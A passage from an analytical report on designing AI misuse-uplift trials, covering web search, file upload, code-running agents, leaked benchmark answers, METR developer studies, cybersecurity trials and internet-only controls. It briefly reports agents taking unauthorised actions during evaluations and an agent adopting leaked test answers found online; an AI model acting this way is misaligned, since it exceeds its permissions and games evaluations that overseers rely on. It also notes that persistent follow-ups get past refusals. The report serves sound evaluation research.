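| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written biology tasks | GPT-4 plus the web; no browsing or data analysis in the model | 1 | At most mild uplift |
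| Anthropic, Claude 3, 2024 | 30 experts | Mixed misuse domains | Claude 3, normal and helpful-only; no tools listed | At least 1 | No significant uplift |
| Meta, 2024 | Pairs of people | Written attack plan | Llama 3 with web search, PDF reading, retrieval and code execution | 3, without deep research | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, Claude 4, 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | Written acquisition plan | Claude without safeguards, with Research tools | 2 plus deep research | Ratios of 1.70 and 2.53 |
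| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025 | 5 per arm | Bench work | ChatGPT o1, text only, with deep research | 2 plus deep research, without uploads | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 at first attempt |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer-based biology tasks | Several models, plus Gemini Deep Research once an hour | Between 2 and 3 | Odds ratio of 4.16; accuracy from about 5% to over 17% |
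| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Bench work over eight weeks | Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT models with image upload; other tools not stated | At least 1, with uploads | 5.2% against 6.6% on the main outcome |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, 2026 | Biologists with PhD-level training | Written virology protocol | Claude Mythos Preview; fewer tools than in the separate agent runs | At least 1 | 4.3 critical failures, against a benchmark of 1.8 |
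| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527 non-experts | Written attack plan | Unreleased Amazon model; tools not stated | At least 1 | Material uplift in the radiological domain only |

Trials that gave participants more tools did not consistently find larger gains. The three largest positive results came from trials with deep research, but one had five people per arm and another had at most ten. Participants in Meta's trial were well equipped with tools but showed no significant gain. Later trials had both better tools and much better models, so a rising trend would not show which was responsible. None of the ten trials separated the two effects by including both a chat-only arm and a tool-enabled arm.

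### Why designers withheld tools

OpenAI gave the most explicit reason for withholding tools. It disabled browsing and data analysis in its GPT-4 models as a security measure. Some participants had a version that did not refuse dangerous requests, and with tools it could have sent requests to outside systems and run programs. This concern became more concrete in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents with live internet access had taken unauthorised actions during evaluations.

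The security argument is stronger for some tools than for others. Letting a model without safeguards control a live browser is hazardous, but letting it run calculations in a sandbox with no network connection is much less so. Anthropic gave its Claude 4 participants a model without safeguards and with Research tools, so at least one developer considered the risk manageable. OpenAI listed the missing tools as a limitation of its study and acknowledged that having them could make the models appreciably more useful.

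Search also leaks information, because the search company receives the model's query and website operators receive its page requests. In a misuse trial, the queries could reveal a sensitive combination of ideas. The model writes them after reading the whole conversation, so they may be more specific than anything a novice would have typed. Queries could also expose confidential test questions, and Zhang and colleagues gave each benchmark a code name to protect against cheating.

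Participants with a browser can still leak the same information themselves. Nearly every trial in the table gave people the open web, and the control groups had nothing else. Withholding the search tool only removes the queries that the model writes. Meta's preloaded library handles this problem better because no query has to leave the system. Its weakness is that the researchers have already found and selected the relevant papers, which a real user would have to do.

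Researchers also need a complete record of what participants did, which ordinary products often don't provide. Hong and colleagues could count image uploads only for the OpenAI and Google models, because the Claude data lacked file exports. They relied partly on software that monitored activity on the trial's own laptops. Deep research reports make a complete record harder to get, because participants see the finished text and may never open its sources.

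But this problem arises mostly when researchers use somebody else's product. If they run the tool loop themselves, their software can store every query, page and program, which is a fuller record than a list of the websites a person visited. The platform that Zhang and colleagues used tracked all model calls, partly to catch control participants who were using AI. Building such a platform takes time, and a trial on a tight schedule may have to choose between detailed logging and a good set of tools.

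Chat-only trials are also easier to repeat, as the previous section explained, but in practice the benefit is smaller than it appears. Hong and colleagues gave both arms the live web for eight weeks and added two sets of new models to the AI arm during the trial. Even with the models' search switched off, the trial would not have been repeatable, because the web and the models would still have changed.

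Cost may explain limits like the one on Gemini Deep Research, and agents that work for hours would cost even more. But these costs should be compared with the rest of a trial's budget. Hong and colleagues scheduled 153 people for 39 four-hour sessions, or nearly 24,000 hours. At an assumed 20 dollars an hour, participants' pay would come to almost half a million dollars before any spending on equipment. Heavy use of tools might add noticeably to the bill, but restricting them is a strange way to save money if it makes the result harder to interpret.

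Finally, the interface in a trial may lack the features of the commercial product. A developer testing a model before release may have only a chat window and no finished search or file system to connect to it. Researchers who want several companies' models in one place have to build a common interface, which doesn't automatically include the features of each company's own product. Zhang and colleagues supplied Deep Research in addition to the models on their platform.

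A missing feature does not always make people worse off. While designing their trial, the Los Alamos researchers gave volunteers a multimodal version of ChatGPT, which could take in and produce video and audio as well as text. They expected untrained people to prefer being shown or told what to do, but the volunteers found the interface distracting and generally relied on the written instructions instead. The model also gave poor guidance about particular equipment, and frequently told people to press a red button that did not exist.

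The researchers switched to o1 with deep research and typed prompts, and these problems seemed to go away. Participants then complained that the answers were too long and detailed, and that searching through them slowed the work. The model, the interface and the search feature all changed at once, so the pilot cannot show which change fixed the red-button problem.

This experience supports testing each feature on a few volunteers before a trial starts. It is weaker support for leaving features out, because a later model may not have the trouble with video that a 2025 model had. It also doesn't show that novices prefer text. Participants in the Hong trial found YouTube more helpful than any model, so they evidently valued demonstrations by a person using real equipment.

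## What do web search and file upload add?

Participants in most uplift trials can already search the web, so a model with a search tool can only change how quickly and how well they use public information. The model can use facts newer than its training data and link to its sources. It may also write a better query than a novice who doesn't know the technical term, and read many pages in the time a person reads one. But it may rely on a poor page, and participants who receive a finished answer with links may check less than those who had to find the pages themselves.

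No published misuse trial has compared the same model with and without web search and file upload. The best evidence on how these features affect people therefore comes from what participants did in trials that offered them as part of a larger package, and from studies of how people use chatbots that cite sources.

### Finding a document and using it

Suppose that a task depends on one key document. Let $f$ be the chance that a participant finds it and $u$ the chance that they complete the task once they have it. If nobody succeeds without the document, the chance of success is $fu$, and the uplift ratio between the AI arm (1) and the control (0) has two factors:

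$$\frac{p_1}{p_0} = \frac{f_1}{f_0} \times \frac{u_1}{u_0}.$$

Search mainly raises $f_1$. In an invented example, 20% of the control arm and 60% of the AI arm find the document the task requires, and half of those who find it finish the task. The success rates are therefore 10% and 30%, a ratio of 3. If the researchers give everybody the document, both arms succeed half the time and the ratio falls to 1, although the model is the same.

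Giving participants the source paper may have removed an advantage of web search on Long-Form Virology, a six-part computer-based problem built on a published paper. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, participants had two hours to study the paper before they started. The control group scored slightly higher than the AI arm (0.582 against 0.534), a difference well within chance. Zhang and colleagues describe the exercise as closer to interpreting a paper than to searching the literature. They also ran four models alone on the problem, with web access but without the paper. Two refused most or all of the prompts, but Zhang and colleagues report that the models consistently located and cited suitable literature. This makes the explanation credible, because a model with web search could have found the literature for a novice who had not been given the paper.

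This explanation is still a guess, because only about 15 people attempted the task and nobody attempted it without the paper. The AI arm did better on the fourth part and the control group did better on the second, third and fifth, so the average may hide real gains and losses, or the differences may just be noise. Another possible explanation is that the participants had the paper but the models did not. Anyone who didn't share it with the model got answers based on whatever the model found or had learned in training, and then had to reconcile them with the paper. In that case, uploading the paper might have helped the AI arm.

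In Meta's trial of Llama 3, only the AI arm received a library of relevant papers, which should exaggerate uplift. Supplying documents to both arms makes sense if the question is whether AI helps people understand and apply them. If a real attacker would have to find the documents, AI's help in finding them is part of the uplift, and the trial should leave the search to participants.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models, asks each of its questions about scientific figures and tables in three versions. In the first, the model gets the image. In the second, it gets the whole paper as a PDF and has to locate the right figure. In the third, it gets neither and has to find the paper first. Comparing the three scores shows whether a model fails at finding the paper, locating the figure or reading it. A trial with enough participants could make a similar comparison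 by randomly giving the document to half of each arm.

### What participants did with search and uploads

Participants often don't use a research tool even when they have one. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people used Gemini Deep Research in 37.5% of the AI arm's tasks. The arm's average therefore understates any help the tool gave on those tasks. Comparing tasks with and without Deep Research wouldn't measure that help accurately either, because people may have saved it for the hardest questions.

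In that AI arm, 93.5% of participants asked a model for help with research at some point. But when Zhang and colleagues asked after each task what kind of help had been most useful, participants named explanations of concepts (35%) more often than information retrieval (25%) or error detection (12%). The researchers also used language models to label the participants' written responses. By these labels, corrections of major errors were about 37 percentage points more common in the AI arm, and lists of resources about 16 points more common. The researchers suggest that error correction, and to a lesser extent the use of sources, may explain the gains better than information gathering does. The interval for error correction runs from 6 to 67 points, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, search may help more by letting people check answers than by supplying facts.

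In laboratory work, models partly replaced web searches. The AI arm in the trial by Hong and colleagues made fewer web searches than the control group and used the models more than any single website. This made some steps faster but not more accurate. In molecular cloning, the AI arm submitted its first request for materials sooner but requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the control group, and the models frequently generated wrong sequences and reagents. Participants had to pick the materials from a spreadsheet of the laboratory's stock, which included irrelevant items. A model could have seen that list through a file upload but not through web search.

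People in the AI arm who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 0.95 per standard deviation, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52). Uploads may still have helped. Participants chose when to upload, and someone whose cells look unhealthy has more reason to photograph them. If uploads helped struggling participants just enough to catch up with the others, the correlation would be close to zero.

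Giving the model web search probably adds little to what participants already get from YouTube, which both arms rated most helpful. A search tool usually returns text, so the model can recommend a video or summarise a transcript, but the participant still has to watch the demonstration.

### Whether people check the sources

Links let people check an answer, but many don't follow them. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems with less accurate references. *Search Arena* (2025), which analyses people's preferences between answers from models with web search, found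 that they favour answers with more citations. These results suggest that citations make an answer more persuasive whether or not people read them.

Trial participants may be more careful than ordinary users. Zhang and colleagues found that 83.1% of participants with AI tried to verify a model's output at least once. This is a much weaker test than the click rate, since a single attempt in many hours of work counts, but these participants also had more time and harder questions than ordinary users. They were overconfident, but less so than the control group. When participants with AI said they were 100% confident, they scored about 0.45 on average, against about 0.35 for equally confident people in the control group.

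Checking sources seems to help people judge when to rely on an answer, although some who check still rely on it too much, according to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments. The paper also reports that people engaged more with evidence they could open inside the answer, for example with a dropdown button, than with links to other sites. Two trials that use the same model and search engine could therefore get different results because their interfaces display sources differently.

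The harm from not checking a model's answers depends on how often the model is wrong. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), participants answered three medical questions after seeing an AI-written summary that the researchers had deliberately made incorrect, and their accuracy fell. The experiment shows that people will accept a fluent wrong answer, but not how often they would encounter one in normal use.

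Some errors occur because the model answers without opening the pages it finds. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave several models the same search results and found that, depending on the model, they answered between 2.6% and 76% of questions using only the short snippets in the results list. Answers based on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.7% when the model had opened a page. Citations failed to support the claim at similar rates (6.4% against 1.6%). A participant who sees a link under an answer may reasonably assume that the model has read the page, but sometimes it has not.

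Researchers can measure how often people check a chatbot's answers by recording the addresses of the pages they visit. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) did this with 199 people who had a chatbot for answering questions, and also used the addresses to tell whether they checked with a web search or another AI. An uplift trial that already logs browsing could report the same figures for each arm.

### Answers posted online

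Web search creates a problem for any trial that uses public test questions. A few participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found full questions online from two of the study's benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult questions from many fields) and LAB-Bench (questions on practical biology research). The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. They continued with LAB-Bench, where participants could find very few of the questions, and asked people not to look at the answers.

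A request like that works only if participants can tell when they are looking at a posted answer, and a searching model may find and use one before the participant has seen the page. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and found that Gemini Deep Research visited a page containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them. They also followed Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent from Alibaba, step by step through six medical benchmarks. Once it retrieved a page with the answer, it usually dropped its earlier reasoning and adopted that answer, and its accuracy rose above 95%.

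Answers leaked online can raise or lower the measured uplift. Suppose that without leaks the control group answers 5% of questions correctly and the AI arm 17%, a ratio of 3.4. If a tenth of the answers are online and the models find all of them while the control group finds none, the AI arm scores about 25% and the ratio rises to 5.1. If the control group also finds them all, it scores 14.5% and the ratio falls to about 1.7.

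In the same study, novices with AI scored 0.278 on Humanity's Last Exam, higher than the best model working alone (0.211). Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model is valuable on open-ended questions. But some participants had recognised the questions online, so leaked answers could also explain the gap, and with only 18 questions it could be chance.

The surest protection is a task with no answer to look up. The laboratory trials hardly face this problem because participants have to produce a physical result, such as a healthy batch of cells. For written tasks, researchers can write new questions, keep them private, and search before the trial to make sure nothing similar is online. Reusing even a new public benchmark is risky because participants may be able to find its tasks online. Laurent and colleagues, for example, have released the LABBench2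 tasks on a public hosting site.

Blocking the sites that host benchmarks is a weaker defence. Wang and colleagues point out that exam questions also circulate on forums and revision sites, and that a visit to a hosting site doesn't prove that the agent saw an answer. They recommend closed test environments, private or newly generated questions, and complete search logs. Researchers can use the logs to compare what the model retrieved with the answer key. On one benchmark, their automated version of this check caught 83% of the leaks that human reviewers confirmed and raised no false alarms. A trial could then drop the affected questions for both arms.

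Another option is to limit the model's search to a fixed copy of the web. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, lets models search only pages stored by 1 October 2026. A copy made before the researchers publish their questions cannot contain them, and every participant would search the same web. But participants could still use the live web in their own browsers unless those were also limited to the copy, which would make the control group's internet less realistic.

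### The same model with and without search

Benchmarks can isolate the effect of search because researchers can run one model twice and change only the search. Wang and colleagues did this with Tongyi DeepResearch. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, is the share of questions for which the agent retrieved a page with the answer.

| Medical benchmark | Search off | Search on | Gain in points | Answer retrieved |
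|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 | 2.7% |
| MMLU, medical questions | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 | 3.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical questions | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12.2 | 0.9% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 | 24.3% |

Leaked answers probably explain a good part of the gain on MedMCQA, but they can't explain the gain on MedXpertQA, where the agent almost never found one. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam by up to 4 points. They compared the score on all the questions with the score on those where the agent's searches turned up no suspicious sites, which assumes that the two sets were equally hard. The agent retrieved the answer to only 3 of the 149 questions, so copied answers can account for at most 2 points.

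The gains in other comparisons vary just as much. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports that five leading models gained between 1.5 and 5.2 points from their own web search on a knowledge test across many disciplines. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, search raised accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 points. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a test in which answering a question usually requires one particular biology paper. Models did far better with a retrieval tool, but the tool's library held every source paper, so finding the right one was much easier than on the web.

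Search helped least when the task called for judgement. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) tests how well models judge the quality of scientific papers. Web search barely improved their scores and sometimes lowered them. Tools that returned structured data about publications usually worked better, because the web results mixed useful evidence with distractions. Overall, the gains seem largest when the answer is in a document that is new to the model, and small when the model can already answer questions on the subject or has to weigh the evidence.

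These results don't directly transfer to people. Without search, the model can't look anything up, but a trial participant with a chat-only model still has a browser. Built-in search may therefore add much less for a capable participant than it does on a benchmark. Benchmarks also start with a well-formed question, and a novice may not know what to ask. Participants don't always use good answers in their final work either, since models alone often outscored novices using models in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

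Having web search also doesn't guarantee that a model uses it well. In a follow-up, *OWE-Bench* told two models to research earlier work before writing any code. It gave the same instruction in matched runs without web access, where the models had to rely on what they already knew. This separates the effect of the instruction from the effect of web access. A trial that trains only its AI arm could use a similar control.

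*Search in Transition* (2026) includes a small comparison in which university students working on English-test problems averaged 80% with a search engine alone, 88% with chatbots alone and 90% with both. The 2-point gain from adding search is weak evidence, because the students may have differed in more than their tools. English grammar and essay writing are also well covered in a language model's training, so search had little to add. A novice who needs one obscure paper might gain much more from it.

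## What changes when the AI can run code and act by itself?

Web search and file upload give a model more information, but the participant still has to do the task. Code execution and agents let the AI do part of the task itself. If the task is to write a working program, a participant with a chat-only model asks why the program fails, reads the answer, edits the code and runs it again. A participant with an agent describes the program they want, and the agent writes it, runs it and corrects it until it passes a test. The participant then accepts the result or sends it back.

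### From advice to delegation

Participants take advice from a chat model but delegate work to an agent. A trial of a chat model therefore measures how much they learn from it and how well they act on its advice, while a trial of an agent mostly measures how well they supervise it: whether they state the goal properly, notice when the agent has gone wrong, and get it back on track.

Let $a$ be the chance that an agent completes the task correctly with nobody helping. Let $w$ be the chance that a participant spoils a correct result, for example by rejecting it or making a change that breaks it, and $r$ the chance that they notice and repair a failed one. A participant with the agent then succeeds with probability

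$$p_T = a(1-w) + (1-a)r.$$

In an invented example, $w$ is 10% and $r$ is 20%. If the agent alone succeeds 30% of the time, participants with the agent succeed 41% of the time, 11 points higher than the agent alone. If the agent alone succeeds 90% of the time, participants succeed 83% of the time, 7 points lower than the agent alone. The two rates are equal when the agent's success rate $a$ is $r/(r+w)$, which here is two thirds.

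With a very strong agent, $p_T$ depends almost entirely on the agent. If 100 people then all hand the task to the same agent, the trial gives little more information than 100 runs without people, and costs far more. The formula is crude, because $r$ and $w$ will change as agents improve. A better agent's remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot, which would lower $r$, and people may learn to leave good results alone, which would lower $w$.

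### Which cloning errors could software catch?

At a laboratory bench, people can delegate only the computer work to an AI. The molecular cloning task in the trial by Hong and colleagues shows how much that might matter. Participants had to build two plasmids (small rings of DNA), given the sequences of both plasmids and of 17 ready-made DNA fragments. They had to choose the right fragments and reagents, join the fragments, grow the product in harmless bacteria, and purify it. A company sequenced the DNA in their samples and returned the results within a day. Participants succeeded only if both plasmids matched their targets.

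Hong and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that participants got useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled with cloning, where the models had to analyse sequences and recommend particular fragments and reagents. The models often got these sequences and reagents wrong, and participants in the AI arm asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

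A language model can drop or change a letter in a DNA sequence because it writes the sequence out piece by piece. A program can copy the sequence exactly and compare any proposed design with the target before the participant orders anything. The table sorts the likely errors by whether software could catch them.

| Error | Could software catch it? |
|---|---|
| A wrong or missing letter in a sequence | Yes, by comparing it with the supplied file |
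| Fragments that would not join into the target plasmid | Yes, by simulating the assembly |
| A reagent that the laboratory does not stock | Yes, if the participant supplies the stock list |
| A stocked reagent that doesn't suit the method | Sometimes, if the software has the rule or the supplier's instructions |
| A mutation in the finished plasmid | Yes, once the sequencing results are back |
| A wrong volume, a contaminated sample or a mislabelled tube | No, though later measurements may reveal that something went wrong |

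The sequencing service already showed participants in both arms when a plasmid was wrong, so software would mainly catch design errors earlier, before anyone spent days at the bench on a design that could not work. In an eight-week trial with unlimited attempts, saving those days could help a lot.

The counts also suggest that the AI arm had trouble getting every detail right. In that arm, 22 of 77 people made at least one nearly correct plasmid, against 18 of 76 in the control group. But only 12 of those 22 went on to make both plasmids correctly, against 14 of the 18 in the control group. The numbers are small, and the comparison isn't fair, since the AI may have helped some weaker participants get as far as the first plasmid. Still, Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four tasks, and the AI arm was ahead at every one except the final step of cloning.

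A repeat of this trial with code execution could well find more uplift in cloning. The results for cell culture would probably change less, because the hard part there is handling living cells. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to models with additional tools, easier interfaces, or tools that automate laboratory workflows. Some participants may already have had code execution. If so, they either didn't use it or it wasn't enough, and a repeat would have to train people to use it.

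### When the model does better without the person

The largest gap between the AI and control arms in the study by Zhang and colleagues came from a programming task in the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, a set of three tasks designed to test AI agents. About 15 people with programming experience attempted each task, with up to five hours to finish. On the task with the largest gap, which involved breaking genes down into fragments, the AI arm averaged 0.778 and the control arm 0.167. The AI arm also did significantly better at programming a liquid-handling laboratory robot. Nobody in either arm scored on the third task, so it gives no information about uplift.

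If each person either passed or failed, 0.778 and 0.167 would match 7 of 9 people passing in one group and 1 of 6 in the other. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, but with so few people its size is very uncertain. Participants used chat models and Gemini Deep Research. Despite the benchmark's name, Zhang and colleagues don't describe an agent that did the task for participants, so the gap seems to show how much advice can help people who already know how to program. An agent might have done better or worse, and the researchers report no score for models working alone on these tasks.

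On other benchmarks, the models often did better without a person. On a test of molecular biology techniques, models alone scored 0.492, experts without AI scored 0.325 and novices with AI scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 0.605 and novices with AI scored 0.422. A novice who copied the model's answers to the molecular biology questions would have scored about twice as high as the average novice with AI.

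Most participants did not copy the models' answers blindly. Although 80.5% asked a model for direct answers to key questions, 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. These findings would make sense if the models were usually right but novices often couldn't tell when they were.

The comparison is a little unfair to the novices, because researchers identified the highest-scoring model only after grading the answers, while participants had to choose between models, some of them weaker, without knowing which would score highest. Models alone also did not always beat novices with AI. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the average model alone scored 0.411 and novices with AI scored 0.413. Novices with AI also scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, possibly because of the leaked answers.

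With an agent, a person is no longer involved in most of the steps where they could reject a correct answer or introduce a mistake. On computer-based tasks, people using an agent should therefore score closer to the model working alone than people using a chat window do. An attacker who accepts whatever the agent produces might do better than a conscientious trial participant who checks it, so a trial that reports only the average for assisted participants could understate the risk of misuse.

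Running the agent alone has the opposite weakness, because someone still has to choose a suitable goal, start the agent and deal with refusals. In the cybersecurity trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. A test that counts each refusal as a failure misses what a persistent person would eventually get.

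### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR (2026) describes two trials in which experienced programmers worked on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The trials measured productivity, not misuse, but they are relevant here because agents came into common use during the second one and made the results very hard to interpret.

In both trials, developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly marked each one "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". Developers recorded how long each task took. Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill mattered less. The first trial used data from February to June 2025, and tasks took longer when AI was allowed. The second began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks.

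| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR called the later figures, which look like a turnaround, an unreliable signal and announced that it was changing the design. By then, many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and more of them declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others.

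Among the developers who stayed, 30% to 50% said in a survey that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on six and 60% on four. The true average saving is 30%, but if the developer submits only the first six, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

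Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The unfinished tasks were probably the long ones, and losing them makes work without AI look faster than it was, which also hides some of AI's benefit. METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the speedup for these developers, which seems right, but the data can't show how much larger the true speedup is. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent reanalysis, estimates a speedup of about 20%, compared with about 6% for the whole trial, but it uses values deliberately chosen to favour a high speedup.

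METR lists several ways to change the design. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to work without AI. With fixed tasks, developers could not choose what to submit. Randomising people instead of tasks would also stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but some would have to give up AI completely, and a speedup would be harder to detect with the same number of people.

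The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which had fixed tasks and randomised people, shows no sign of this problem. Twelve people in the control group and 13 in the AI arm dropped out or missed too many sessions. But the participants were novices in the summer of 2025, working on tasks they had never done with AI. A control group of people who use agents every day may be much harder to keep.

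### People with agents in cybersecurity

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to use either an agent or a chat model for the same task. The nearest comparison comes from RAND, which tested people with chatbots and later ran an agent on the same challenges.

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the trial with people. Aguirre and colleagues recruited 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026 and gave half of them access to models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants worked on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises on deliberately vulnerable systems. Three "attack chains" each linked several steps into a complete operation.

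Most of the differences between participants with and without AI were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for participants with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, as one would expect from advice. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to carry on.

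In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then ran the same challenges with Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than 20 dollars. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only to work around hung processes. People with chatbots had mostly failed to solve the harder challenges in eight hours.

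The difference can't all be credited to the agent, because the models were also newer and the operators were researchers, with no control group. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had left on a target system, which saved time and money. Unless researchers restore the system before every run, a later run starts with an advantage, which would inflate an agent's score in any trial. The practice systems also had no defenders who could detect an intruder.

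The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. I expect this is mostly true, given how simple the prompts were, but nobody has yet tested it with novices.

A hacking contest in November 2025 suggests that agents don't help everyone equally. Hack The Box, a company that runs such contests, set 36 challenges over 72 hours for teams with and without AI agents. According to SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the company analysed 120 teams with agents and 958 without. Experienced teams gained a lot from agents, while less skilled teams had weaker results. Hack The Box calls this a controlled comparison, but the teams apparently chose for themselves whether to enter with AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

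The pattern is the reverse of RAND's, where novices seemed to gain more. Perhaps a chatbot teaches basics that skilled people already know, whereas skilled people handle an agent's mistakes more easily because they can recognise them. This is speculative, because the RAND differences were mostly insignificant and the contest was not randomised. If this is right, the disadvantage for novices should shrink as agents improve and leave fewer failures to repair.

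Other cybersecurity studies put people and agents side by side without measuring uplift:

- *From assistance to autonomy* covers a live contest with 95 participants, 41 of whom took part in a study of how people work with an AI assistant. The researchers also ran four autonomous agents on the same new challenges. The part about people is qualitative, so it describes how they collaborated with the assistant and cannot give an uplift ratio.
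- Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, studied novices who used an agentic framework in hacking contests. They were interested in how it shaped the novices' learning.
- *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* pitted agents against ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. An agent system called ARTEMIS found 9 valid vulnerabilities and outperformed nine of the ten professionals. But only 82% of its reports were valid, which means that about 2 of 11 were wrong, and a user with no security training might not know which ones.

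### Measuring delegated work

When a developer delegates work to an agent, even the time a task takes becomes ambiguous. Some of METR's developers found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 5 minutes writing instructions, the agent runs for 40 minutes, and the developer spends 10 minutes checking the result. Elapsed time falls from 60 to 55 minutes, a saving of 8%, but the developer's working time falls to 15 minutes, a saving of 75%.

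Both figures are correct, and a trial should report both. Elapsed time matters if an attacker has to finish before somebody notices. Working time matters if one person can supervise several attempts at once, because the number of attempts could then grow without more people. A trial can't measure that growth if it gives each participant one task at a time or forbids them to do anything else while they wait.

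Completion time is also a poor measure if the finished work differs between arms. Some developers told METR that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they could use AI. Others chose different types of task when they had agents. Graders who don't know which arm produced the work can correct for differences in quality, but only if both arms do the same task.

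**Independence** is how much the agent did without the person's help, which a success rate alone does not show. Researchers can count the times a participant stepped in and record what the participant did each time. Restarting a hung process, as RAND's researchers did, takes almost no skill, but suggesting a different approach may take a lot. If nearly all the interventions need little skill, the agent's result without a person is a reasonable guide to what a novice could achieve with the agent.

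Participants can also intervene too little. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions (2026)* lists invented conclusions, unintended misuse of tools and wasted time among the risks of delegating too much security work to AI. A record of interventions would show whether participants caught such problems.

**Retained skill** is what participants can do after they lose access to the AI. Someone who took the AI's advice may have learned the method, while someone who delegated the task may have learned only how to instruct the agent. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* raises this concern about contests in which agents solve the challenges, though there is little direct evidence on how much skill people keep. The difference matters for misuse because a company can close an attacker's account, which removes the agent's help but not what the attacker has learned. Researchers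 could measure retained skill with a final session in which nobody has AI. If the AI group then did worse than the control group, delegation had probably replaced practice.

It also becomes harder to tell who made an error. The participant may have given a poor instruction, the agent may have carried out a good one badly, or the participant may have missed a mistake when checking the result. Even in the cloning task, a participant could request the wrong materials because the model suggested them and the participant accepted the suggestion. The cause matters because training would help participants write better instructions and check results more carefully, but would do little about the agent's own mistakes.

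Finding the cause takes a lot of reading. In its post on the laboratory trial, METR asks how researchers can go through hundreds of pages to notice where models gave wrong advice. An agent's log can include every command and result, so it is more exact than a chat transcript but also much longer. Researchers can make the job manageable by setting checkpoints before the trial, such as a correct design or a working program, and recording whether each was right when the agent produced it and after the participant reviewed it. That gives them separate estimates of $a$, $w$ and $r$ for each stage of the task.

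## What is an internet-only control when search engines include AI?

When OpenAI and RAND ran the first trials, an internet-only control mostly meant asking people not to open a chatbot. Google began showing AI-written summaries in its search results in 2024. Since then, a participant who types a question into a search box may get a language model's answer without asking for one.

### How AI entered the ordinary web

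AI summaries are the most visible change to search engines. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes Google's version, in which a custom Gemini model works with Google's ordinary search ranking to write an answer from retrieved web pages and link to them. A person who reads such a summary has some of what rung 2 on the ladder of configurations provides. AI Overviews spread from seven countries in 2024 to 229 by 2025, and Google claims more than 2 billion users.

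Google's AI Mode goes further than AI summaries by replacing the list of results with a chat in which the user can ask follow-up questions. It is a chatbot with web search. A control group that can open it has most of what the AI arm has, so hiding only the summaries achieves little.

Browsers such as Chrome and Edge now offer assistants that answer questions about the page on the screen. Some websites have their own, such as Reddit Answers, which writes replies based on the forum's posts.

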